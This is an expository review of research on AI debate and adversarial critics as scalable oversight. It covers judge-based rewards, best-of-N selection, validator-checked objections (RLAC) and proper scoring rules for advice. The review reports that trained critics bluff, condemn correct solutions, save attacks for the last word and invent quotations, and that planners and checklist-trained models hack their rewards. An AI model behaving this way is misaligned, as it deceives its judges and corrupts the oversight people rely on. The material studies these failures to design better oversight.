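The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language, as incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof", whether or not anything was wrong. In the long debate it also learned a trap that Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab". In its first critique it said that the solution appeared correct, which left the planner with nothing to answer. It then declared the solution incorrect in its last turn, when the planner could no longer reply.

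The planner could keep improving because correct answers still earned more than wrong ones, as they did in DeepMind's debates. But the size of this difference in reward matters more here than under GRPO, because Wells and colleagues subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose half the answers in a group are correct. If correct answers earn 0.30 and wrong ones 0.10, the advantages are +0.10 and −0.10. If a more persuasive critic pushes the rewards down to 0.03 and 0.01, the advantages shrink to ±0.01 and the planner learns almost nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantages large again, but it would also magnify the noise in the judge's votes.

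Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, with nothing to reward honesty, and in both versions it also has the last word. They suggest two repairs:

- The critic pays a large penalty if the planner can show that a critique is spurious.
- Both sides write their final statements at the same time, so neither can tailor its closing attack to the other's.

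Neither repair is complete. The planner has a reason to call every critique spurious, so someone else has to decide, and a weak judge may get that wrong too. (Other designs avoid relying on the planner's judgment by rewarding the critic only for objections that pass a check.) Simultaneous statements remove the critic's advantage over the planner, but the critic can still save a new accusation for a statement that nobody will answer. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such patches can together make the game robust or whether subtler tricks will keep appearing.

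The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the judge-alone comparison. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its replies to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some of the planner's improvement may therefore come from learning to fit familiar solutions into less space. The experiment shows that a planner can improve while its critic bluffs. But it had no frozen critic, so the planner might have improved just as much with an untrained critic, which would have had no practice at bluffing.

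### Selection as a stand-in for training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared optimised and unoptimised critics directly. Training both sides under many conditions is expensive, so they imitated it with best-of-N selection, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Selection pushes in roughly the same direction as training, towards whatever the judge rewards, but changes no weights. For each question the procedure works as follows:

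1. The planner writes many answers.
2. The critic writes many critiques of each answer.
3. The judge reads each answer with each critique and gives a probability that the answer is correct.
4. For each answer, the researchers calculate the score it would get against a critic that draws m critiques and uses the most damaging one.
5. They then calculate which answer a planner would choose if it drew n answers and kept the one with the highest of these scores, and how often that answer is correct.

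No extra sampling is needed for steps 4 and 5. If a pool contains N items and r is an item's rank, with N the best, the chance that best-of-n selection picks that item is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

A small tree with invented numbers shows how this works. The planner has written one correct and one wrong answer, and the critic has written three critiques of each.

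| Answer | Judge's score without a critique | Score with each critique | Average | Score against a best-of-two critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

A planner that picks at random is right half the time. A best-of-two planner picks the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. Without a critique, the wrong answer scores higher, so accuracy falls to 25%. With an unoptimised critic, whose effect is shown in the average column, the right answer scores higher, so accuracy rises to 75%. Optimising the critic lowers both scores by 0.11 but doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays at 75%.

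Optimisation can also do harm. Suppose the most damaging critique of the correct answer is a bluff that lowers the answer's score to 0.05 instead of 0.30. The correct answer still has the higher average score, 0.52 to 0.40. But a best-of-ten critic would nearly always find the bluff, and the wrong answer would then score higher, 0.11 to 0.06.

In the real experiment, each question had 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The longer version took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides in the main tests, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model that answered only yes or no. The 28 questions came from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can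 check. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved more than 5% but at most 60% of the time.

Without a critic, stronger selection against a weak judge on the programming problems led the judge to rate the answers higher even as they got worse. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally helped, and on the programming problems and the Lean proofs it reduced the harm from answers that fooled the judge. Replacing the ordinary critic with a best-of-ten critic made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks. The pattern also held for other models and for 30 questions chosen roughly at random.

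A debate gives the judge more text to read and takes more computation, so Arcadia Alignment also let the planner think for as long as the critique and rebuttal would have taken. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Rebuttals also had mixed effects. They raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where the judge accepted many more of the planner's proofs. The planner spoke last in this experiment, and the judge seems to have accepted too many wrong proofs, whereas Wells and colleagues' judge heard the critic last and rejected too many correct solutions. Whether a final turn helps probably depends on whether the judge can check what the last speaker says, and Lean proofs are hard to check without running them.

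### What the extra critiques were for

A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post distinguishes averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques from searching for the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a lot, but searching added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

In these tests, the frozen critic's score was an average over all the critiques in the pool rather than the score of a single critique, so the bad ones largely cancelled out. This made the "unoptimised" critic a strong baseline, and a better one than a training run would usually have.

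A toy experiment with images points the same way. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* improves on the pixel experiment from 2018. The judge sees only four of an image's 36 squares, and a planner names what the image shows and chooses squares to support its claim. As the planner got better at choosing squares for a fixed judge, its claims became less accurate on all six sets of images, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. Accuracy stayed flat when an opponent chose some of the squares. But debate was never more than 2.9% better than combining the judge's verdicts on random squares. The opponent seems to have prevented reward hacking without adding much information, and a fairly crude critic might be able to do the same.

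In the Arcadia experiment, the effect of optimising the critic varied between questions, which the averages don't show. It raised accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, where a stronger critic could find an input on which the program failed. It lowered accuracy on one problem, where even the strongest critique only argued that the program's search method could miss the cheapest option, without finding an input on which it did.

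In one of the published successes, the critique that persuaded the judge relied on a wrong calculation. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The planner's formula was wrong. It gave 6 for two arms of length one, where the correct answer is 5. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 for that case, so it could only insist that the formula must fail elsewhere, and the judge gave the planner a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case and called the formula "wrong", and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

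The correct value is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and crossing from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. Both critiques got the sum wrong, but the winning critique's error happened to expose the formula. The same critique would have counted just as heavily against a program that correctly printed 5. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge rewards critics for stating a number confidently, even when, as here, neither the critic nor the judge has worked out the right one.

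The null result has two limits. The estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, because fewer critiques carry most of the weight, and Arcadia Alignment says that its method can't detect small benefits from optimising the critic. The two sides also had no private reasoning, because of its cost. A critic that thinks aloud may name two or three false flaws before it reaches the real one, and by then the judge has good reason to doubt it. A critic that could reason first might gain more from optimisation.

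### When an untrained critic improves the verdict

An untrained critic is useful only if the judge's verdicts improve after the judge reads its critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when this happens, without any training or selection. A stronger model wrote an answer, a copy of that model wrote a critique, and a weaker model from the same company judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike the critics in the other studies, this critic was free to agree or disagree with the answer.

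*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a typical success. A program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. It ruled out only values of s below n. Without a critique, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a tree with three points must have a total of at least 5, but the program would try to build one with a total of 3. The judge checked this small claim and changed its verdict.

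The main measure, macro-F1, averages a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table uses results from a revised version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), which added mathematics.

| Task | Planner and critic | Judge | Answer alone | With one critique | With rebuttals |
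|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
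| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

One critique added between 7 and 19 points in four of the eight rows and made little difference in the other four. Elasky and colleagues count five successes, because they compare debate with a planner that defends its answer at length and no critic to contradict it. For gpt-oss on mathematics, that defence made the judge's verdicts worse, and debate only brought them back to where they had been with the answer alone. (A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate. In plain accuracy, the five gains over a defended answer range from 2.5 to 10.9 points.)

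Rebuttals added almost nothing in the successful pairs from the original paper, where verdicts with and without them agreed 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues don't claim this holds in training, where later turns might matter more.

In the five pairs of the original paper, two conditions separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. Second, the judge had to check the critique instead of summarising it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one.

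In one of the failures, a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic said so. The judge defended the program by describing a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the code. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can suggest a rule but not establish one. In their data, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it isn't clear whether one alone would be enough.

Later figures make the successful judges look less careful. With Qwen3.5-122B as the critic and Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the judge's recall (the share of cases it recognises) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but the revised *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of what the critic says.

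A judge does well by mostly believing its critic, as long as the critic is honest. This critic lost nothing by agreeing with a correct answer. With a reward of 1 − r, it would lose by agreeing, and would use the judge's trust to get correct answers rejected. So these results are good evidence for an honest, untrained critic but little evidence for training one to win. One commenter called the design a "scaffolded grader" instead of a debate, and Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial.

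### Why DeepMind's frozen critics may have failed

If untrained critics can improve both verdicts and answers, it is puzzling that they didn't help at DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues give the result in one sentence, without figures, and describe the runs as preliminary. The result could be wrong, but several differences between the experiments might also explain the discrepancy.

The most obvious factor is how strongly the planner is optimised. A frozen critic and a frozen judge form a fixed grader, and in their blog post Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws. A frozen critic's advice can also go stale, as Kim and colleagues argue about writing. On this view, a frozen critic only delays the point at which more optimisation makes results worse. A best-of-twenty planner may never reach that point, although some of the curves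 in the Arcadia experiment had started to bend downwards.

Selection also misses behaviour that the model almost never produces. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge. A pool of 50 solutions has only a 0.5% chance of including it. In a training run with hundreds of solutions per step, the trick turns up every few dozen steps, gets a high reward and becomes more common. It can then spread to other questions, as the impersonations did in DeepMind's judge-alone run. The Arcadia procedure can't show this spread because it treats every question separately.

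The tasks differ in difficulty as well. With a critic and a rebuttal, the Arcadia planner was close to the highest possible accuracy on programming and grid puzzles, so a better critic could add little. DeepMind's problems still left room for improvement at the end of training.

The critic's advantage over the judge also differed, though less obviously. Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than the Arcadia judge, while DeepMind's planner solved slightly fewer problems than its judge before training. If the frozen critics were at about that level, then under Elasky and colleagues' condition we would expect no benefit from the start, and the failure would be due to weak critics, not to freezing.

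The same point casts doubt on what co-training contributed. DeepMind's planner and critic share their weights, so training the planner in mathematics also improves the critic's grasp of the problems. The co-trained critic may have helped because it had become better at mathematics, rather than because it had been trained to win arguments. Kenton and colleagues also had planners and critics from slightly earlier and later points in training play against each other, and found that the critics improved visibly for only about the first quarter of the run. If that is right, developers might be able to train a critic briefly and then freeze it.

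### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would train the planner by reinforcement learning on problems it can't yet solve reliably, with the same learning rate, word limit and judge throughout, and change only the critic:

1. No critic.
2. A frozen critic that is clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.
3. The current planner with a critic's prompt, but no training on its critiques.
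4. A critic co-trained to win votes.

The runs would have to continue well past the point where the planner without a critic starts to get worse. The answer key would be used to measure the planner's accuracy and the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, but not to compute rewards.

If the planner's accuracy holds up as well with the frozen critic as with the co-trained one, the critic doesn't need training, at least on such problems. If accuracy declines with the frozen critic but not with the third, the critic needs to keep up with the planner's ability but doesn't need to practise winning. DeepMind's conclusion would be right only if the fourth critic did clearly better than the third.

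At the scale Wells and colleagues used, with 512 debates per step, a run of 100 steps costs about $250. Three repetitions of all four conditions would cost about $3,000. Harder problems need longer solutions and probably a stronger model, which Wells and colleagues estimate could multiply the cost by ten.

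## Critics paid only for objections that pass a check

A critic rewarded according to a judge's verdict on the whole plan, like Wells and colleagues' critic, can earn reward with false objections. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for "reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", bases the reward on the objection itself. The critic names one fault, and an outside check, the validator, determines whether the fault is real.

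### One fault, one check

One of their tasks is writing short biographies:

1. The planner writes eight sentences about a given person.
2. The critic names the claim it considers most clearly false, and the sentence that contains it.
3. The validator checks that the sentence really makes this claim. If not, the critic gets nothing.
4. The validator checks the claim against Wikipedia.
5. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the planner 0. If it is true, the critic gets 0 and the planner 1.

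Without the third step, the critic could falsely attribute a claim to the biography and be rewarded when Wikipedia contradicted it. DeepMind's critic fooled its judge in a similar way, by inventing quotations.

For programming problems, the critic supplies an input on which it expects the program to fail. The validator runs both the program and a reference solution on that input, and the fault is real if the outputs differ, so the critic doesn't need to know the right output. In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, in which the critic must also predict the right output and earns the reward for breaking a program only if its prediction is correct. Their trained critic broke the program and predicted the right output in 37.0% of its attempts on programs known to contain bugs, compared with 16.2% for an earlier method that learned from a fixed set of examples.

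The reasoning behind RLAC is that a plan is sound only if it meets every requirement, so one confirmed fault is enough to reject it. Training therefore aims at

$$\max_{\text{planner}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

where R is 1 if the output a for task s meets the requirement c that the critic picked, and 0 if it doesn't. Against a perfect critic, a biography with one false claim and a biography with twelve would both earn 0. Real critics miss things, so the better biography survives more often and the planner has something to learn from.

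### Why bluffs and habits stop paying

Suppose the planner writes biographies of scientists and makes two kinds of mistake independently. At first, 60% of the biographies give the wrong year for a prize and 30% name the wrong employer. The table shows the average reward different critics would receive, using invented numbers.

| What the critic does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
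| Always disputes the year | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always disputes the employer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Disputes a claim that is true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds a false claim whenever there is one | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Disputing the year earns the most reward at first, so training makes the critic do it more often. The planner then loses reward for wrong years and learns to get them right or leave them out. It does not yet lose reward for wrong employers, so they stay as common as before. By the third round, disputing the employer earns three times as much reward as disputing the year, so training now favors disputing the employer. An unfounded objection earns no reward in any round, however confident it sounds, because the validator checks only the claim.

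The reward doesn't teach the critic to stay silent when a biography has no errors, though. The prompt asks for exactly one error, so the critic has to dispute something true. Every possible objection then earns 0, so training doesn't favor one over another. The critic can therefore keep inventing faults, as CriticGPT does, and a supervisor should ignore its objections until the validator has checked them.

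The planner may also start getting years wrong again once the critic has moved on to employers. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, and bases half of the planner's reward on passing them. But it deletes a test once the planner passes it, so the critic would have to rediscover a bug that returns later. It also uses separate models for the two roles, so that no model can earn easy reward by writing trivial tests for its own programs.

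### Fewer checks for similar accuracy

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with two alternatives. One checks every claim in every biography, and the other trains on the scores of a learned reward model without checking anything. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter planner.

| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share of claims that are true | Checks during training |
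|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

For eight-sentence biographies, RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the exhaustive method. These biographies contain about 30 claims each, while the critic made four objections per biography. For four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 claims, RLAC needed 4.4 times fewer checks. These figures leave out the compute used to run and train the critic.

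The gain in accuracy is less certain, since the test covered only 50 people. With a 4-billion-parameter planner, RLAC averaged 83.1% and exhaustive checking 79.3% over three runs each, with standard deviations of about 1.6 points. The same software, FactScore, supplied the rewards and graded the test, so a planner that had learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes would also have scored well.

The programming results don't have this problem, because the researchers used separate benchmarks. RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter planner's average score from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3, and training with a learned reward model lowered it to 49.1. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the fixed set, but it trained on only 9% of the problems, so it ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

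One example shows what the critic learned. A program was supposed to resize a drawing and fill the new area with empty pixels, but it returned a blank canvas. Before training, the critic tested the program on an empty drawing, which couldn't reveal the bug because the correct output was also blank. After training, it used a drawing with four filled pixels, so the bug would show when they disappeared.

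### Freezing the critic

Wu and colleagues also ran RLAC with a frozen critic, which helps show whether the critic needs training. In biographies by the 4-billion-parameter planner, 82.5% of the claims were true with the frozen critic and 81.7% with the trained one, a difference well within the noise. But with the frozen critic the planner learned to say less, making 17.8 true claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training. With the trained critic it made 21.6.

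The two critics' objections differed much more. Late in training, about 19% of the frozen critic's objections were right. That is little better than picking claims at random, since roughly 81% of all claims in the biographies were true. The trained critic's objections were right about 40% of the time, twice as often as a random pick.

On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The planner reached 92.1% on the HumanEval benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164. These results are strong evidence that training helps the critic keep finding faults, but much weaker evidence that it makes the planner more accurate.

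### Learning from planted errors

A critic can also train on deliberately inserted faults. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic against a "sneaky generator", a model that rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution to include a subtle error. The critic gets +1 and the generator gets −1 if the critic catches the error, and the rewards are reversed if it doesn't. The critic also has to judge correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

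An altered step is judged by its effect on the final answer. The planner that wrote the solution completes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if the planner succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This method needs no human labels for individual steps, but it does need a way to check the final answer. It also excludes errors that the planner sometimes corrects.

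On ProcessBench, a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% after imitation to 77.7% after two rounds of the game. On another benchmark, PRM800K, the first round raised the share of wrong steps the critic caught from 74.2% to 86.1%, but it also raised the share of correct steps the critic rejected from 32.2% to 40.6%. After the second round, those shares fell to 76.9% and 25.2%.

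The second round worked only with a suitable opponent. The updated sneaky generator fooled the updated critic just 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the improvement by instead having the updated generator play the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

The critic also guided planners, which had to rewrite any step it rejected. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 47.0% to 54.5%, about as much as taking a majority vote among five solutions without a critic, which gave 55.6%. Combining the two methods gave 62.8%, which suggests that the critic and voting caught different mistakes.

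Li and colleagues warn that training on planted bugs may teach a critic to detect artificial flaws. They therefore sample ordinary attempts at a problem and keep the wrong ones that pass the critic's current test. The critic in *SPC* did improve on errors nobody had planted, which is reassuring. But on DeltaBench, which uses long solutions from reasoning models, it caught only 52.8% of the wrong steps.

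Another weakness is that the game rewards the critic's verdict and not its explanation. Shao and colleagues addressed this problem with critiques of critiques. RLAC avoids it because the fault itself has to pass the check.

### When the validator is wrong

RLAC depends on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones, the share of the planner's claims that were true fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after. Consistent validator mistakes could do more harm than random ones, because the critic can learn to exploit them. For example, if the validator rejects true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, the critic can earn reward by disputing obscure facts, and the planner will learn to leave them out.

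In programming, the reference solution can contain the same bug as the planner's program. If the reference had also returned a blank canvas, the outputs would have matched, and the trained critic would have received no reward for a correct objection. The researchers used a language model to write the references and kept only those that passed the existing tests. They repeated the experiment with references from a different company's model, GPT-4o, and got almost the same average score, 56.5 instead of 56.6.

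Often there is no reference solution or encyclopedia to check a claim against. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tried RLAC on questions about people, using a frozen copy of the planner's starting model as the validator. To reduce bias, the validator did not see the planner's full answer and was not told that a critic had picked the claim.

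| Task | Before training | After RLAC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a speaker is joking | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| Why someone in a video acts as they do | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| Whether a speaker's sentiment is positive | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Following a user's stated preferences | 44.7 | 55.3 |

The large gain came on the task where the evidence is often written out in the conversation, and the loss came on humour, where a transcript and a few video frames may provide very little evidence. To save computing power, the researchers trained the critic in RLAC, a rival method in this study, on fewer examples than RLAC's original design calls for, so a full version might do better.

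It makes sense to use a program to check whatever a program can settle. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards (2026)* does this for models that work with images, sending each requirement either to a program or to a judge model. It found that combining program checks with showing the judge only the information needed reduced false approvals that a planner could exploit.

### Sound parts and an unsound whole

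A misleading text can pass even a perfect check of its individual claims. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rewrote summaries of stories so that every event was true but the order was wrong. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

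FactScore, the source of RLAC's Wikipedia check, scored 50.45 at telling the honest summaries from the misleading ones, where guessing would score 50. A language model that judged each summary as a whole scored only 64.23, so replacing the validator with a general judge wouldn't solve the problem. RLAC's critic would also struggle to raise the objection, because it is prompted to give one wrong claim from one sentence in at most eight words.

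Plans can fail in the same way. Each task in a schedule may be realistic on its own, even though three of them need the same engineer in the same week. A critic can report that conflict as a single fault only if the validator can compare the tasks.

Using many checks doesn't help if each one counts separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* trained a model to give medical advice and rewarded it for each item it covered on a checklist. The model covered more items, but its advice became less appropriate than before training. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came 2,165 characters in. Grouping the same items and counting a group only if the answer satisfied every item in it reversed a third of the decline.

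### Objections that nobody can check yet

Whether a validator can settle an objection depends on what the objection is about. A plan to move a company's office might attract these:

| Objection | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| "The lease ends in May, not June." | Reading the lease |
| "These steps take 14 weeks, and you have allowed ten." | Adding up the steps |
| "The script that moves the customer data fails on empty fields." | Running the script |
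| "The move will cost too much time." | Moving |
| "You would be better off staying." | Moving and also staying, which is impossible |

The last two objections could easily matter most, but if they can't earn reward, training will teach the critic to leave them out. Suppose the critic thinks there is a 70% chance that the move will take too long, but when that is true, the validator can confirm it in advance only one time in five. Raising this objection earns 0.14 on average. Disputing the lease date earns an average of 0.50 if there is an even chance that the date is wrong, so the critic will dispute the lease date instead.

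Some forecasts contain a smaller claim that someone can check now. "The move will take too long" might be based on the claim that a building permit takes six weeks when the plan allows two, which the permit office can confirm. The critic then has a reason to give its evidence, which is useful in itself. But a forecast based on experience with similar moves may not include a claim that can be checked now. Waiting for the result isn't always possible either. If the manager cancels the move, nobody finds out how long it would have taken.

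In machine-learning research, the check is usually possible but expensive, because it means running the experiment. *Verify Less, Evolve More (2026)* used a trained critic's scores in place of experiments while training a research agent. On two tasks, clustering data and generating graphs, the agent generally kept improving over up to 160 training steps. But a critic can learn to predict results only where earlier results exist, and most companies don't move often enough to provide them.

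## Payment rules under which honest advice pays

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay for advice that nobody can test once someone has followed it, as with the cancelled office move. A decision-maker, called the principal, asks an expert what each option would lead to, picks one, and can base the expert's pay only on what happens next. The aim is to find payment rules under which the expert earns the most by giving honest advice.

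### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if experts expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee of $5 is also proper, although it gives experts no reason to be accurate.

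Squared error is strictly proper. If a critic gives a plan a probability p of success, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the plan succeeds and p² when it fails. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only if p = q, so lying carries a penalty. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the plan is, which the critic normally can't change.

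That changes when the forecast decides which plan the principal tries. Suppose plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 10% of the time. If the critic reports both numbers honestly, the principal tries A, and the critic's expected penalty is 0.24. If the critic claims that A has only a 5% chance but forecasts B honestly, the principal tries B and never tests the false claim about A. The critic's expected penalty is then 0.09, because the outcome of a plan that nearly always fails is easy to predict.

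Paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast, as a prediction market does, encourages a different lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is one third. An honest report would lead the company to choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing because the wind forecast hadn't improved. So the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless. The company then invests in solar, and the expert earns 2/9 of a point for the more accurate solar forecast. A critic paid this way earns nothing for finding the flaw in a bad plan unless the company goes ahead with it.

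### The impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm identified the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the principal chooses without randomness. A false forecast about an option the principal wouldn't have tried anyway is never checked against an outcome, so it can't lower the forecaster's payment.

A principal could accept that and ask only for an honest forecast of the chosen option and a guarantee that it is the best one. But Othman and Sandholm also proved that no symmetric rule achieves this with a single expert who forecasts every option, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A symmetric rule, such as squared error, rewards accuracy equally whether the outcome is good or bad.

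The principal can get round the result by sometimes trying a plan that looks worse, giving the critic a stake in success, or paying a second expert.

### Sometimes trying the worse plan

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out which rules are proper when the principal chooses partly at random. A rule can make honest advice score strictly higher in expectation than dishonest advice if every option has some chance of being tried and the principal adjusts the scores for that chance.

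For example, the principal tries the better-looking plan 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and divides each penalty by the probability of having chosen that plan. An honest critic's expected penalty is then

$$0.95\cdot\frac{0.24}{0.95} + 0.05\cdot\frac{0.09}{0.05} = 0.33$$

The probabilities cancel, so the critic gains nothing by changing which plan is the favourite. If it claims that A has a 5% chance, it only adds a squared error of 0.55², which raises the total to about 0.63.

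To keep the advice honest, the principal must try B one time in twenty. Few principals would keep a promise to do that if B would bankrupt the firm. The scores also become very noisy. If B succeeds after a forecast of 10%, the penalty is 0.81 divided by 0.05, or 16.2. If the principal tries B only once in a thousand cases, the penalty is 810. Hudson adds that the smaller these probabilities are, the more training data a model needs to learn from them.

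Choosing between plans at random isn't enough to make several experts forecast honestly in a market. Chen and Kash give an example in which the principal chooses between two plans with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success, using a scoring rule that is strictly proper for a single expert. In a market based on that rule, an expert who agrees with the current forecasts of 80% and 70% does best by changing both to 75%, which leaves the principal with no reason to prefer either plan. The 2014 paper solves this for experts who think only about their current forecast, but the principal must still give every option some chance of being chosen.

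### A share in the result

If the outcome is either success or failure, there is a simpler fix. Othman and Sandholm's rule pays 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, where p is the probability of success the critic reports. This is the squared-error score plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest critic who believes the probability is q expects to earn q². That is 0.36 if the principal tries A and 0.01 if the principal tries B, so the critic now expects to earn more from the better plan.

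In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer derive the form of every proper rule of this kind when there are more outcomes and the expert recommends one option. The rule gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's project. Each share pays, say, $1 per unit of benefit to the principal, and the price of a share rises as the expert buys more.

In the simplest case, success is worth 1, the expert can buy any fraction x of a share, and x costs x²/2 in total. An expert who expects the plan to succeed with probability q makes an average profit of

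$$xq - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

which is highest at x = q. With plan A, the expert buys 0.6 of a share and expects to make 0.18. With plan B, the figures are 0.1 and 0.005. The expert therefore recommends A, and the size of the purchase tells the principal how likely A is to succeed. This is Othman and Sandholm's rule at half the stakes.

Shares can strictly reward only an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of the project's expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any extra reward for accuracy about something else, such as the chance of one particular disaster, would give the expert a reason to recommend options where that thing is easy to predict. An expert who estimates a plan's expected value at 7.6 therefore has no financial reason to say whether that figure includes a 5% risk of catastrophe, which is often what supervisors want to learn from a critic.

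The same reasoning rules out short-selling, which means profiting when the project goes badly. A debate critic with a reward of 1 − r is much like a short-seller, except that its reward depends on the judge's verdict rather than on how the project goes.

These rules reward good advice only if the principal measures its benefit correctly. Suppose the firm uses first-quarter sales as its measure. Plan A hits the sales target 50% of the time, and a third plan, C, hits it 80% of the time but ruins the firm's reputation. With the pricing above, the expert expects to make 0.125 from A and 0.32 from C, so it recommends C, which is terrible advice even though the 80% forecast it reports is honest. An outcome reward based on a poor measure likewise trains a critic to recommend plans that score well on the measure, even if they harm the principal.

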